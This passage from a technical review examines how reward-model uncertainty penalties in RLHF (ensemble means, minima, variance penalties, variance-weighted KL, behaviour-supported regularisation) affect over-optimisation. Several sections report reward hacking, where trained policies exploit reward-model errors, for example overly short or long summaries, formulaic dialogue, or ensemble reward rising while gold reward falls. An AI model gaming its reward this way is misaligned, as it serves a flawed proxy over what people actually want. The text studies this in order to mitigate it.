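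No person judged the selected responses. Liu, Lu and Sun cite evidence that Eurus-RM-7B's scores correlate strongly with human preferences, but a correlation over ordinary responses need not hold for responses that another reward model has selected for high scores. If both models overrate long or confident answers, a response could score higher on Eurus-RM-7B and still be worse for readers. Asking people to compare the two responses wherever the rules select different ones would show directly which rule's choices they prefer.

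### Ensemble penalties: the experiments of 2023

Most work on policy training measures uncertainty by the spread of scores across an ensemble of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus λ times their variance. The five models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same data, but with different random seeds.

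A larger reward model with 7 billion parameters, the gold model, labelled the training comparisons and evaluated the results in place of people. In some runs, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually fell as n grew under the mean, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. The mean can be high just because one member of the ensemble greatly overrates a response.

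Over-optimisation was harder to eliminate in policy training. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the minimum and the variance penalty only reduced it. Adding a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point, eliminated it with a coefficient of 0.01 and did not noticeably lower the final score. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

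These results show that a penalty on disagreement can work when the members' errors differ. The experiments could not detect errors that human annotators share, because the gold model supplied both the labels and the evaluations. The label flips were random, so they did not favour any kind of response.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On a summarisation task, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

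Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from the same 16 candidates more than half the time, on both the summarisation task and a dialogue task. The disagreement grew as a policy was trained against one of the models, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Test accuracy on ordinary responses had not revealed this disagreement.

Ensembles of five reward models generalised better than single reward models, especially when their members differed in pretraining. Taking the minimum of the members' rewards worked worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation.

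No ensemble removed reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the dialogue policy overused formulaic answer formats. All members of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so disagreement between members could not be used to detect them.

### One formula for the three rules

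Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They treat the reward r of a response as a random variable, with the ensemble's scores as its possible values. They then imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards at a cost of β times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The expected reward plus this cost, at the adversary's best choice, is

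−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

The formula gives the mean when β is very large, because shifting probability is then penalized too heavily, and the minimum as β approaches zero. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the mean minus a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten ensemble members score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2. The formula gives −0.46 for β = 1 and −1.84 for β = 0.1. Because the scores are not close to normal, the variance penalty with β = 0.1 gives −11.6, far below any member's score.

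Hahami and colleagues propose using the KL coefficient from policy training as β, so that developers need not tune λ separately. They acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal. For example, the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used would imply λ = 50, whereas λ = 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n experiments. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and they stress that the result depends on the accuracy of the distribution of r. An error shared by all ensemble members would shift the whole distribution.

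### Variance-aware policy optimisation

Banerjee and colleagues put the uncertainty into the KL penalty instead of into the reward. In ordinary training, the penalty for making a response more likely depends only on how much its probability rises. They multiply this penalty by the variance of the response's reward, so the policy can move further towards responses whose rewards are less uncertain.

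If each estimated reward equals the true reward plus independent normal noise with a known variance, a policy trained with a weighted penalty is provably no more likely to fall below the starting policy's true reward than one trained with an unweighted penalty. This result does not guarantee a higher average reward.

The printed formula for the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r̂/(βσ²)). This makes the policy depend on the arbitrary constant that can be added to all the rewards. With β = 1, rewards of 1 and 2, and variances of 1 and 4, the exponents are 1 and 0.5, which favours the first response. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes the exponents to −2 and −0.25, which favours the second. Solving the problem with the probabilities constrained to add up to one gives the exponent (r̂ − η)/(βσ²) instead. Here η is a constant for each prompt that changes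 by the same amount as the rewards, so the shift cancels. The training algorithm uses the penalty directly, so this error does not affect it.

For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with the variance-weighted penalty and 80 without it. In one combination, they trained the small language model GPT-2 on rewards from an ensemble of ten reward models and used a larger reward model to judge the results. With the weighted penalty, the share of policies that did worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%, and the variance of the final reward across policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012. The average reward was 0.34 with the penalty and 0.31 without it, a difference well within the noise. In the other six combinations, the risk also fell and the average reward stayed about the same.

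Those six provide little evidence about estimation error. In them, a language model gave each text an interval of scores to represent disagreement in a diverse population, which is label noise. The training reward was a random draw from the interval, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The noise therefore averaged to zero, which made a shared error impossible. A useful further control would be an ordinary KL penalty strong enough to keep the policy equally close to its starting point, since smaller changes to a policy also reduce the variation between runs.

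### Errors that do not shrink with more data

A penalty based on sampling variance becomes smaller as comparisons accumulate, whether or not the model is right. In the one-feature example with 90% of comparisons at z = 1, the fitted reward difference at z = 3 converges to 2.12, but the true log-odds are 1.39. The model overestimates the difference by 0.73 however many comparisons developers collect:

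| Comparisons | Standard error at z = 3 | Penalty with λ = 1.96 | Overestimate after the penalty | λ needed to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.061 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.72 | about 120 |

A team that doubled its annotation budget would apply a smaller penalty to the same mistake, because the standard error measures only how far the estimate is likely to be from the pseudo-true parameter.

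In an ensemble, errors common to all members have the same effect. Afrin and Shihab estimated how many independent models would be as precise as a panel of four reward models. If the errors of J models have equal variances and an average correlation of ρ, averaging the models is as precise as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Their estimate for the panel was about 1.5, which implies a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, averaging any number of models would reduce the standard deviation of the error by at most 25% below that of a single model. The estimate probably overstates the correlation, because they measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes look like an error shared by all four.

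They also compared ways of combining five reward models on school mathematics problems, where solutions can be checked against an exact answer instead of by a judge. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and at least one was correct for 44 problems. The best single reward model selected a correct solution for 9 problems, the mean of the five for 12, and both the minimum and a penalty on disagreement for 13. Using several models seems to have helped, but penalizing disagreement was barely better than averaging. With so few correct solutions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

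Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the error that an ensemble's members share by comparing the ensemble with two outside measures of quality whose own errors are unrelated. An error that appears against both measures must then belong to the ensemble. On the mathematics problems, 80 pairs of solutions were far too few for a useful guaranteed bound, and they estimate that one would require about 100,000 pairs.

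### Does variance still flag unfamiliar responses?

Defenders of variance penalties can reply that a penalty need not measure the whole error, as long as it is larger where the reward model is less reliable. The one-feature example partly supports this. The standard error at z = 3 is three times that at z = 1, and the model overestimates the reward difference at z = 3 but slightly underestimates it at z = 1. The penalty is therefore larger where it is needed, although it is too small with λ = 1.96. Developers could choose λ by checking the selected responses against new human labels, but λ would then no longer correspond to a confidence level, and they would have to raise it as the dataset grew.

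Eisenstein and colleagues observed growing disagreement within the ensemble during policy training. This also supports the reply, since it shows that an ensemble's spread can increase as the policy moves away from the reward models' training data. The gains from the variance penalty in Coste and colleagues' experiments support it too.

Reward models seem to be much less reliable far from their training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training responses, and called a new response unsupported if it contained a token that this model ruled out. They then compared responses from policy training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with a larger gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses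 but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones (chance would give 50%). Unsupported responses also became more common as policy training went on.

However, ensemble disagreement did not give enough protection there. Dai and colleagues trained policies against an ensemble of four reward models, combining their scores by taking the minimum or by penalising variance. The policies still over-optimised, with the ensemble's reward rising while the gold reward fell. Dai and colleagues attribute this to ensemble members overrating the same unfamiliar responses. A frozen or shared pretrained network makes such agreement likely because every member extrapolates from similar features.

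Their own method assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token during policy training and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged, rather than relying on disagreement. In experiments with three sizes of reward model, this kept the gold reward rising even when the policy moved far from its starting point. The experiments used a gold model in place of people, which is also the main limitation of the work by Coste and colleagues.

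Distance from the training data also misses errors on responses close to that data. The reward model and the gold model disagreed about 24% of the time even on pairs with supported responses. If annotators consistently prefer long answers, long answers are common in the training data, and neither a distance measure nor a variance penalty will flag them.
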